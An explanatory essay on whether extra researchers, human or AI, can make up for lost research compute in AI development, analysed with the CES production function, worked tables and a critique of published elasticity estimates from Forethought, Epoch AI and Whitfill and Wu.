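# Can extra researchers make up for lost compute in AI research? Substitution and the CES production function

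## What does it mean for researchers to replace compute?

The two main inputs to research into better AI methods are cognitive labour, which is the thinking and coding done by people or AI systems, and research compute, which is the computing power used to run experiments. Suppose a laboratory loses half the chips it uses for experiments, perhaps because a government has blocked their sale, but still has money to hire. Could extra researchers keep its research on pace? Would it need twice as many, ten times as many, or more than the whole field contains? Forecasters face the same question when they ask how fast AI could improve once AI systems do the research, and governments face it when they consider limits on chips.

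### What researchers do and what chips do

Researchers choose which ideas to try, design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Chips run the experiments, usually by training one model with the new idea and one without it so that researchers can compare the two. People cannot do a chip's arithmetic at any useful speed, so researchers replace compute only indirectly, by learning the same things from less calculation.

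Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists the main ways researchers can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers can think harder about which ideas to test and design each experiment to answer more questions. They can also use a smaller model, or stop a run as soon as the result is clear. A run stopped a fifth of the way through uses a fifth of the compute. Programmers can also tune the code so that the same chips do more work.

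Researchers could probably get more out of the chips they already have. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that research jobs tend to use chips less fully than big training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments. Past innovations also took less compute than one might expect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Nine took a negligible number of operations. Several innovations of this kind rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, though a brief test may still need many chips at once. However, Barnett counted only the experiments in the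 published papers, and earlier failed attempts may have used much more compute.

Extra labour cannot remove the need to run experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much cognitive labour while its compute grew only at the usual rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that jobs were already queueing for chips. They tentatively guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, a much smaller increase than the 900-fold increase in labour.

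Running smaller experiments is the most tempting way to save compute, but some ideas show their full benefit only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A laboratory that could run only the smaller test would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales. Both runs are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how many other ideas behave this way. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms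 advance capabilities* treats whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key crux.

### Three uses of chips

AI companies use chips for more than experiments, and people in the field call all of it "compute". Research compute runs experiments to find better methods. Final training compute trains the models meant for release. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as AI researchers inside the company.

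Final training runs took up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at three AI companies. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, out of a total of about $5 billion, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest was not all research compute in the strict sense, since it also paid for synthetic training data and for models that were never released. OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

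### Substitutes and complements

A production function is a formula economists use to calculate output from the quantities of the inputs. For AI research, the inputs are labour and compute, and the output is research effort, a single quantity that represents how much useful research a given mix of the two produces.

A hypothetical team wants to know whether a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, beats its current one. One researcher could launch 100 training runs in a week without much thought. With two researcher-weeks of careful design, the team could get an equally good answer from 50 runs, and with five it might need only 25. On a graph with labour on one axis and runs on the other, these three points lie on what economists call an isoquant, a curve of input mixes that give equal output. Saving the first 50 runs takes one extra researcher-week, and saving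 the next 25 takes three more because the team has already made the easy savings.

The slope of that curve at any point is the rate at which the team can trade researchers for chips without losing output. It equals the ratio of the two inputs' marginal products. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. When jobs are already queuing for chips, one more researcher mostly lengthens the queue, so the marginal product of labour is low and that of chips is high. When chips sit idle because nobody has finished the code, the reverse is true.

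Two inputs are substitutes when one can readily take the other's place. For example, a programmer who makes the training code run 10% faster helps the laboratory about as much as 10% more chips would. Inputs are complements when each is worth little without the other. If the only way to learn whether a design works in a very large model is to train one, a thousand extra researchers can't replace the compute needed. Research includes plenty of both kinds of work, so researchers can replace compute to some degree, and even complements can stand in for each other a little. How well a laboratory can make up for lost chips depends on how quickly the number of researchers needed to replace each further chip rises. Forecasters often model this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which describes how replaceable the inputs are with a single number, positive for substitutes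 and negative for complements.

### From research effort to software progress

Research effort can produce software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods that yield more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, if a model takes a month to train on 1,000 chips this year, an equally capable model would take a month to train on 100 chips next year.

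Economic models of AI research therefore tend to have two steps. In the version that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fit to data, human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute first combine into research effort, and research effort then drives improvements in algorithms. A common formula for the second step, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also uses, is

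rate of improvement in *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is the level of the software, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1. When it is below 1, people working side by side partly duplicate one another, and twice the effort gives less than twice the progress. The exponent *β* is positive and captures the way ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δR*^*λ*/*A*^*β*, which falls as the software gets better. If *λ* and *β* both equal 1, each doubling in the level of the software halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles too. Nobody can make the same discovery twice, and Tadepalli gives two easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on.

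Labour and compute appear in this formula only through *R*. If a laboratory that loses chips can hire enough people to restore *R* to its old level, software progress continues as before, whatever the values of *λ* and *β*. The question of replacing compute therefore involves only the first step, which makes it much easier to handle.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this convenience depends on later ideas not needing bigger experiments than earlier ones. Among the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that took a meaningful amount of compute, the compute used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of that growth probably occurred because researchers had more chips to use, so it does not show that they needed them.

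### Compute cuts and labour booms

People who work on chip policy ask how much AI progress would slow if laboratories had less compute, while AI forecasters ask how much it would speed up if AI systems supplied abundant labour and compute stayed fixed. In both cases labour becomes plentiful relative to compute, and a little arithmetic converts an answer to one question into an answer to the other.

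We assume, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that doubling both researchers and compute doubles research effort. They argue that this assumption loses no generality, because the second step can account for any advantage or drawback of size. Halving compute then has the same effect as halving both inputs and then doubling the number of researchers. If doubling the number of researchers with compute unchanged would raise research effort by 40%, a laboratory that lost half its compute and hired nobody would keep half of 140%, or 70%, of its research effort.

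Extra staff can make up for losing half the chips only if extra staff alone, at full compute, could double research effort. To make up for losing nine-tenths, they would have to be able to multiply it by ten. So a forecaster who thinks unlimited AI labour could never speed up research more than fivefold at fixed compute must also think that no amount of labour could make up for losing nine-tenths of the chips.

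The guesses from Forethought's interviews illustrate the trade-off, if we take the speed of progress as a rough stand-in for research effort and ignore the scenario's growth in compute. If 900 times the labour only doubles research effort, a laboratory would need 450 times its current labour to make up for losing half its chips. If the same increase in labour multiplies research effort by 20, the laboratory would need 45 times its current labour to make up for losing 95% of its chips. Five people's guesses from 2024 are too little evidence to tell which is nearer the truth. No company could hire on either scale, so the labour would have to come from AI systems, which need chips of their own.

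This question matters to forecasters because it affects whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving its own software while hardware stays fixed. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers but no more chips, so the acceleration may stall if labour is a poor replacement for research compute. Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulations, but "compute" in that model means the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could only make an explosion less likely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and research compute replace each other at four leading laboratories, but two versions of their model gave divergent results.

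Whether researchers can replace compute matters to governments that are considering limits on AI training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and monitor large clusters of chips. The limit would have to keep falling, because software progress reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model each year. Restricting chips might slow that progress by limiting experiments, but only if researchers cannot work around the shortage. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations suggests that they often could. A cap of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Closing Window* concludes that a government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably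 have to restrict some of the research as well as the chips.

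## What does the CES function say about making up for lost compute?

With the CES function, a forecaster who picks two numbers can calculate how many researchers a laboratory would need after losing any given share of its chips. The formula is

*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *Y* is research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is cognitive labour. The compute weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The substitution parameter *ρ* can be any number up to 1 and sets how easily one input can take the other's place.

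The formula is a kind of average, and at *ρ* = 1 it is the ordinary weighted average, so a laboratory could keep replacing chips with researchers at a constant rate until it had no chips left. As *ρ* falls, the scarcer input counts for more. When *ρ* is very negative, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input, so a laboratory short of chips gains almost nothing from extra researchers alone. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give left and right shoes as an example of this extreme.

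### Where the formula comes from

Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the CES function to economics in a 1961 paper about how industries replace workers with machines, though this was not its first use. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, mentions earlier uses by Solow and by Swan in 1956, and reports that another economist traced it to a 1954 paper by Dickinson. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) treats it as something several people discovered at about the same time.

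The new function was more flexible than the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Economists could use the CES function to estimate how substitutable the inputs are, instead of assuming one particular degree of substitutability as Cobb-Douglas does. The 1961 paper did this for manufacturing industries, using census data from 19 countries.

Economists usually report these estimates as an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, rather than as *ρ*. Suppose a laboratory wants a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible. It shifts money between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount. With the CES function, this happens when

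*K*/*L* = [*α*/(1 − *α*) × *w*/*r*]^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

where *w* is the price of labour and *r* is the price of compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the best ratio of compute to labour rises by 1/(1 − *ρ*) per cent. That percentage is the elasticity of substitution, so *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). It is the same at every mix of inputs, which explains the name "constant elasticity of substitution". If researchers became 10% more expensive relative to chips, a laboratory with a *ρ* of −0.4 would use about 7% more compute per researcher, and one with a *ρ* of 0.61 would use about 28% more.

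The compute weight is harder to interpret because its value can depend on the units used to measure the inputs. Embrey (2019), in *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions*, gives the example of a goldsmith who spends $4,000 on 100 grams of gold and $4,000 on a month of skilled labour. With a *ρ* of 0.5, the weight on gold for the same business is 1/11 if the goldsmith measures gold in grams and 100/101 if in tonnes.

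We can fix this by measuring each input and the output as a multiple of its level at some starting point, so that *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal 1 there. The goldsmith's weight is then one half whatever the units, which is gold's share of the spending. For a laboratory, *α* becomes the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute. If the laboratory has chosen the cheapest mix, *α* is also compute's share of its spending on the two inputs. All the figures below use this scaling.

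### How much labour replaces lost compute

Suppose a laboratory's compute falls to a fraction *k* of its starting level, and the laboratory hires until its research effort is back at 1. Call the labour it needs *ℓ*. Setting *Y* to 1 in the formula and raising both sides to the power *ρ* gives

*α* × *k*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *ℓ*^*ρ* = 1

and therefore

*ℓ* = [(1 − *α* × *k*^*ρ*)/(1 − *α*)]^(1/*ρ*)

This is the compensating labour as a multiple of current labour. For example, if a laboratory with 100 researchers loses 90% of its compute, *k* is 0.1. With an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.2, *k*^*ρ* is about 1.585 and the expression in square brackets is about 0.415. Raising that to the power 1/*ρ*, which is −5, gives about 81, so the laboratory would need about 8,100 researchers.

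Whether extra researchers can make up for lost compute depends mainly on the sign of *ρ*. When *ρ* is positive, the compute term *α* × *k*^*ρ* shrinks as the laboratory loses chips, reaching zero when none are left. The labour term then has to grow from 1 − *α* to 1 to keep output unchanged, which takes a finite number of researchers. Labour can therefore make up for any loss of compute.

The formula would divide by zero when *ρ* is 0, but as *ρ* approaches 0 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*). Compensating labour is then *k*^(−*α*/(1 − *α*)). With an *α* of 0.5 this is 1/*k*, so a laboratory left with a tenth of its chips needs ten times as many researchers. Compensating labour grows without limit as *k* approaches 0, but it is finite unless the laboratory loses all its compute.

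When *ρ* is negative, the compute term grows as a laboratory loses compute. The outer exponent 1/*ρ* is also negative, so a larger total means less research effort. Hiring lowers the total by shrinking the labour term, but that term can't go below zero. Once the compute term alone reaches 1, no number of researchers can restore the laboratory's old research effort. This happens when *k*, the fraction of its old compute that remains, is at or below *α*^(1/|*ρ*|), where |*ρ*| is *ρ* without its minus sign.

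Extra labour can make up for any partial loss of compute when *ρ* is positive or zero. With a *ρ* of zero, the Cobb-Douglas case, a laboratory can make up for losing 99% of its chips, or even 99.99%. Labour can make up for losing all compute only if *ρ* is positive, but an export control or shortage is unlikely to cause a total loss. In practice, the two cases differ in how much labour the laboratory needs, as the table shows for an *α* of 0.5.

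| *ρ* | *σ* | 10% of compute lost | 50% lost | 90% lost | 99% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.6 | 1.10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 2.1 | 20 | 6,600 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 81 | impossible |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.6 | impossible | impossible |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.13 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The entries are multiples of current labour. The value 0.61 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies. The value −0.4 comes from Epoch AI, which, according to Forethought, took an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing.

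For a 10% loss of compute, *ρ* hardly matters. The laboratory needs between 10% and 13% more labour in every case in the table, and the exact figure depends much more on *α* than on *ρ*. Nerlove reports a similar calculation by the economist Richard Nelson about economic growth. Between 1947 and 1960, the capital stock grew about 3% a year faster than the labour force. With that gap, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1 changes the predicted growth rate by only about 0.01 percentage points a year.

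This makes *ρ* hard to measure, since small changes in the mix of inputs provide little information about it. That difficulty may partly explain why Nerlove's survey found that slight changes in the period or the definitions produced drastically different estimates. For a 99% loss of compute, however, even lowering *ρ* from 0 to −0.1 raises the labour needed from 100 times to 6,600 times the current amount.

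The hypothetical team testing a new optimiser illustrates a slightly negative *ρ*. It could replace 100 training runs and one week of a researcher's time with 50 runs and two weeks, or with 25 runs and five weeks. An *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.1 fit those trades almost exactly, giving 2.1 and 5.0 weeks. If the same curve continued, the team could manage with ten runs and 20 weeks of the researcher's time. With a single run, it would need about 6,600 weeks, or 127 years of one person's work, which would be hard to guess from the encouraging early trades.

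At a *ρ* of −0.4, lost compute becomes hard to replace much sooner. To keep its research effort unchanged, a laboratory that loses half its chips needs 2.6 times its labour, one that loses three-quarters needs 29 times, and one that loses 80% needs about 350 times. Beyond a loss of about 82%, no amount of labour is enough. The labour needed rises steeply because each new researcher adds less as compute gets scarcer. After an 80% loss and the hiring to offset it, a further 1% of labour would raise research effort by only about 0.05%, while 1% more compute would raise it by 0.95%.

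"Impossible" in the table means that the laboratory cannot get all its research effort back, though hiring can still recover some of it. With a *ρ* of −0.4, a laboratory that loses 90% of its compute and hires nobody keeps about 24% of its research effort. With ten times the researchers it would have 39%, and with unlimited researchers it would approach 57%. The threshold alone therefore doesn't show how much a compute cut would slow a laboratory.

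### Research with no compute at all

With a positive *ρ*, the formula gives a definite number of researchers who could replace all of a laboratory's compute. Setting *k* to zero leaves

*ℓ* = [1/(1 − *α*)]^(1/*ρ*)

which is about 3.1 when *α* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.61. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers could give up every chip it uses for experiments, hire about 2,100 more people, and make algorithmic progress as fast as before. Trammell and Korinek state the general rule: when *ρ* is positive, neither input is essential, and when it is zero or negative, production needs some of both.

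This seems implausible for machine learning. Without compute, the researchers could still read papers, prove theorems and rewrite code, but they couldn't train a model to find out whether an idea worked. They couldn't do the arithmetic by hand either. Even the smaller of the two training runs in the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM took 10¹⁵ operations. It would take 3,100 people about 10,000 years to finish it, with each person doing one operation a second without sleep.

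Forethought describes a way labour could replace compute completely, and tentatively credits the idea to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate any experiment by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. Forethought says this would not be feasible in practice and offers it only to show that a negative *ρ* cannot be right in the absolute limit.

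That is fair in principle, but it doesn't support the figure of 3.1, because the thought experiment needs unlimited labour, not about three times the present amount. AI systems doing research also run on chips. An AI model uses far more operations to reason through a multiplication than a chip uses to do it directly, so having AI systems do the calculations this way would use more compute than it replaced.

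So a *ρ* of 0.61 cannot describe AI research all the way down to zero compute, though it could still describe smaller losses. A laboratory could conceivably make up for losing half its chips with 1.6 times the researchers, especially if it had been wasting many of those chips. A forecaster who uses a positive *ρ* should therefore say how large a loss it is meant to cover, because *ρ* may not stay the same over large changes.

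### Speed-ups and compute cuts are mirror images

A laboratory that loses nine-tenths of its chips can make up for the loss with extra labour only if extra labour could have multiplied its research effort by ten before the loss. More generally, if f is the smallest fraction of its compute on which a laboratory could keep up its research by adding labour, then adding labour at full compute could speed up its research by a factor of up to 1/f.

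To prove this, let *S* be the ceiling that research effort approaches as labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1. In the CES function, multiplying both inputs by *k* multiplies research effort by *k*, so with compute at *k* the ceiling is *k* × *S*. The laboratory can regain its old research effort of 1 only if *k* × *S* is greater than 1, that is, if *k* is greater than 1/*S*. The argument uses no other property of the CES function, so it holds for any production function that scales in this way.

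For a CES function with a negative *ρ*, the labour term approaches zero as labour grows, so *S* equals 1/*α*^(1/|*ρ*|), the reciprocal of the threshold derived earlier. The same scaling applies to the amounts of labour. At a *ρ* of −0.2, a laboratory needs 81 times its labour to make up for losing 90% of its compute. To raise its research effort tenfold at full compute, it needs ten times that amount, or about 810 times its original labour.

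Forethought published a table of maximum speeds for different values of *ρ*, all with *α* = 0.5. The last column of the table below adds the matching limit on compute cuts.

| *ρ* | Maximum speed-up with unlimited labour | Smallest share of compute that labour can make up for |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 4 | 25% |
| −0.2 | 32 | 3.1% |
| −0.15 | 102 | 1.0% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 0 | no limit | any share above zero |

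The laboratory needs slightly more than the share in the last column, since at exactly that share it would need infinite labour.

Forethought argues from these maximum speeds that economists' usual estimates of *ρ*, which it reports as about −1.2 to −0.15, are too low for AI research. Because abundant researchers would have so many ways to save compute, Forethought finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

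The last column offers another test of that judgement. Someone who thinks unlimited labour could speed up research at least 30-fold must also think that enough researchers could keep up today's pace with a little over 3% of today's chips. Some people will find that easy to accept, given how wasteful many experiments are. Others may find it much less plausible than the equivalent claim about speed, in which case they should lower their estimate of the maximum speed-up.

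However, Forethought's table describes the speed of software progress, while the compute threshold concerns research effort. The two are interchangeable only if *λ*, the exponent on research effort in the formula for software progress, is 1. If *λ* were 0.5, a 32-fold ceiling on research effort would limit the increase in speed to about 5.7-fold. With the same *λ*, someone who was confident that speed could rise 32-fold would have to believe that research effort could rise 1,024-fold. By the mirror-image rule, labour could then make up for the loss of 99.9% of compute.

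Forethought also suggests that it makes little difference where *ρ* falls between −0.2 and 0 until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. That threshold seems too high. With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, research effort rises about 32-fold if *ρ* is 0 but only about 10-fold if it is −0.2. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 316 and 20. The threefold gap at a thousand times the labour would already matter a good deal to anyone forecasting the first year after AI systems take over the research.

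Whether a software intelligence explosion can keep going also depends on the sign of *ρ*. Whitfill and Wu consider AI systems that can do everything human researchers do, and whose numbers grow as software improves while the stock of chips stays fixed. If *ρ* is positive, progress accelerates without limit whenever *λ* is greater than *β*, the exponent that captures how much harder ideas become to find. If *ρ* is zero, this requires (1 − *α*) × *λ* to be greater than *β*, so with an *α* of 0.5, *λ* would have to be more than twice *β*. If *ρ* is negative, research effort has a ceiling, and any positive *β* eventually ends the acceleration. Progress could still speed up a great deal before then, particularly if *ρ* is only slightly negative.

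In another model of AI research, a negative *ρ* may describe substitution between inputs other than compute and labour. Tadepalli, for example, uses a CES function with an elasticity below 1 to combine the tasks that make up research. The scarce input in that model is the work that AI systems cannot yet do, so the model's elasticity can't go into the formula for compensating labour.

### The compute weight matters too

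Forecasters have mostly argued about *ρ*, and an *α* of 0.5 is often just a convenient assumption. Forethought describes *α* as less important for its purposes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI, assumes as an illustration that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, which corresponds to an *α* of 0.5 if speed is proportional to research effort.

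Changing *α* can matter as much as changing *ρ*. At a *ρ* of −0.4, extra labour can make up for lost compute only if more than about 5% of the compute remains when *α* is 0.3, 18% when *α* is 0.5, and 41% when *α* is 0.7. Adding labour while compute stays fixed can speed up research by at most about 20, 5.7 and 2.4 times, respectively. If *α* is 0.7, a laboratory that lost half its chips would need 31 times as many researchers to make up for the loss, compared with 2.6 times if *α* is 0.5.

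A low compute weight (*α*) can outweigh a less favourable *ρ*. With an *α* of 0.3 and a *ρ* of −0.4, a laboratory could make up for losing 90% of its compute with about 14 times its original labour. With an *α* of 0.5 and a *ρ* of −0.2, it would need 81 times. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where *ρ* is zero, the same loss takes 2.7 times the labour if *α* is 0.3 and 215 times if *α* is 0.7.

Unless *ρ* is zero, the compute weight *α* also depends on the mix of labour and compute at the starting point. If *ρ* is negative and AI systems make labour abundant, 1% more compute will add more to research effort than before, so *α* will be higher for a laboratory that takes its new mix as the starting point. Using an *α* measured when researchers were scarce would then overstate how easily the laboratory could cope with losing chips later.

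## What do AI companies' spending choices reveal?

Economists can estimate how easily one input can replace another by watching what firms buy when prices change. If laboratories spend a larger share of their budgets on chips when chips get cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu tried this with AI companies in 2025. Before then, forecasters who wanted an estimate had to use one from another industry.

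### A figure from American factories

Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing at about 0.7, or a *ρ* of about −0.4. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this figure to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute and stall before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI offered the figure only as an example. It knew of no good estimate for AI research and said the elasticity there might be 1 or higher.

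Oberfield and Raval got their figure by comparing factories in places with different wages. High wages might reflect unusual technology in the local factories, so they also looked at wage differences that arise for other reasons, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Within a single plant, the elasticity was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The figure for the whole sector is higher because customers respond too. When wages rise, plants that rely on labour have to charge more, and they lose sales to plants that rely on machinery. In the simplest version of the model,

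*σ*(sector) = (1 − *χ*) × *σ*(plant) + *χ* × *ε*

where *ε* measures how readily customers switch between plants' products. The index *χ* is 0 if every plant uses the same mix of capital and labour, and 1 if each plant uses only one of them. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives 0.5 to 0.7 for the sector, which puts the borrowed figure at the top of the range. At 0.5, *ρ* is −1, and with an *α* of 0.5 unlimited labour could do no more than double research effort.

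A laboratory might have a higher elasticity than any of its projects for the same reason. Testing a design for very large models takes a lot of compute, while making existing code run faster may take little. A laboratory short of chips can move people from testing designs to speeding up code, but this helps only if the gains from faster code can make up for the lost design work.

Factories may be a poor guide for several reasons. Forethought points out that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and has much less to gain from optimising every step. The factory estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI systems could supply researchers who are smarter or think faster. And the estimates largely take existing technology as given. Oberfield and Raval find that if firms can also develop new techniques in response to prices, the elasticity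 lies somewhere between their main estimate and 1. This is a reason to expect *ρ* to be closer to zero in the long run, but not a reason to expect it to be positive.

### From prices to an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu assume that a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of researchers and chips that delivers the research effort it wants. Taking logarithms of the CES formula for that mix gives a straight line:

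ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + *σ* × ln(*α*/(1 − *α*))

Here *w* and *r* are the prices of labour and compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity *σ*, and the last term is a constant, so an economist can estimate *σ* without knowing *α*.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to data on OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They report 27 observations, one per company per year, but the listed years add up to only 25. They give each company its own constant, which removes lasting differences in productivity between companies. They assume that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. Because this assumption is most doubtful for 2024, they repeat the analysis without that year.

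| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | PitchBook's headcounts | Includes staff who do no research |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, summed by year | A year without a major model repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Same ratio for every company and year |
| Wages | Company accounts for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much guesswork outside the accounts |
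| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices per operation | Guesswork about which chips each company used; companies also buy chips outright |

These data give an estimated *σ* of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so *ρ* is (2.58 − 1)/2.58, or 0.61. A doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with about six times as much compute per employee. Including uncertainty about the data raises the standard error to 0.66 and gives a 95% range for *σ* of roughly 1.3 to 3.9, throughout which *ρ* is positive.

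### The same data with larger experiments

Whitfill and Wu also tried a second model, in which researchers need near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose compute is a set fraction of the largest current training run. As the largest runs grow, so does the compute needed for each experiment. The number of experiments a company can afford is

*E* = *x* × *K*/*T*

where *T* is training compute and *x* is the number of experiments that fit into one full-sized run. If researchers can learn what they need at a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000. Each experiment then costs *r* × *T*/*x*. Putting *E* and this price into the straight line in place of *K* and *r*, and rearranging, gives

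ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − *σ*) × ln *T* + constant

Training compute is the only new variable, because *x* becomes part of the constant if it stays the same over time. Including training compute lowers the estimate of *σ* from 2.58 to −0.10 (standard error 0.18).

A negative *σ* is impossible in the model. It would mean that a laboratory trying to save money ran fewer experiments per researcher when experiments became relatively cheaper. Because −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero, Whitfill and Wu interpret it as zero, which means that research needs experiments and researchers in fixed proportions. Extra researchers could then not make up for any lost experiments. This is less certain with the larger standard error, 0.42, which puts the top of the 95% range at about 0.7, the same as the original manufacturing estimate.

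The two models give opposite answers because they differ on which input got cheaper. Over the decade, the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, while companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Firms shift spending towards the cheaper input when inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages. If the input is experiments rather than units of compute, companies shifted spending towards the input that was getting more expensive, as firms do when inputs are complements.

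Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Version | *σ*, raw compute | Matching *ρ* | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | 0.61 | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | 0.33 | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | 0.62 | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | 0.56 | −0.01 (0.28) |
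| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.12 | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.64 | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is hard to accept for raw compute, because changing how they calculated compute prices moved the estimate of *σ* from well above 1 to slightly below it. With an *α* of 0.5, a laboratory that lost 90% of its compute would need 2.5 times its labour to make up for it if *ρ* is 0.61, but about 24 times if *ρ* is −0.12. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to tell whether *σ* is above or below 1.

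### One ratio for every company and year

The weakest variable is research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio everywhere, and they acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result. If *K* is always *T*/3, the left-hand side of both regressions is

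ln(*K*/*L*) = ln *T* − ln *L* − ln 3

In the near-frontier model, ln *T* is on the right-hand side too. Subtracting it from both sides leaves

−ln *L* = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) − *σ* × ln *T* + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimate *σ* from the price term alone. With research compute no longer in the regression, that term shows only whether companies had fewer staff when labour was relatively expensive, for a given amount of training compute. If headcount had been random, the estimate would have been near zero whatever the true elasticity, so a result of −0.10 is weak evidence that experiments and researchers are complements. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but much of that fit comes from having training compute on both sides of the equation.

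The training-compute term provides a second estimate of *σ*, which may well differ from the first. According to the last equation, if wages and chip prices stayed constant, headcount would grow by *σ* per cent for each 1% growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Those rates imply a *σ* between about 0.4 and 0.8, and allowing for falling chip prices would raise that estimate. The calculation is crude and its figures cover different periods, but it suggests that researchers could replace near-frontier experiments to some extent, even on the same assumption about research compute.

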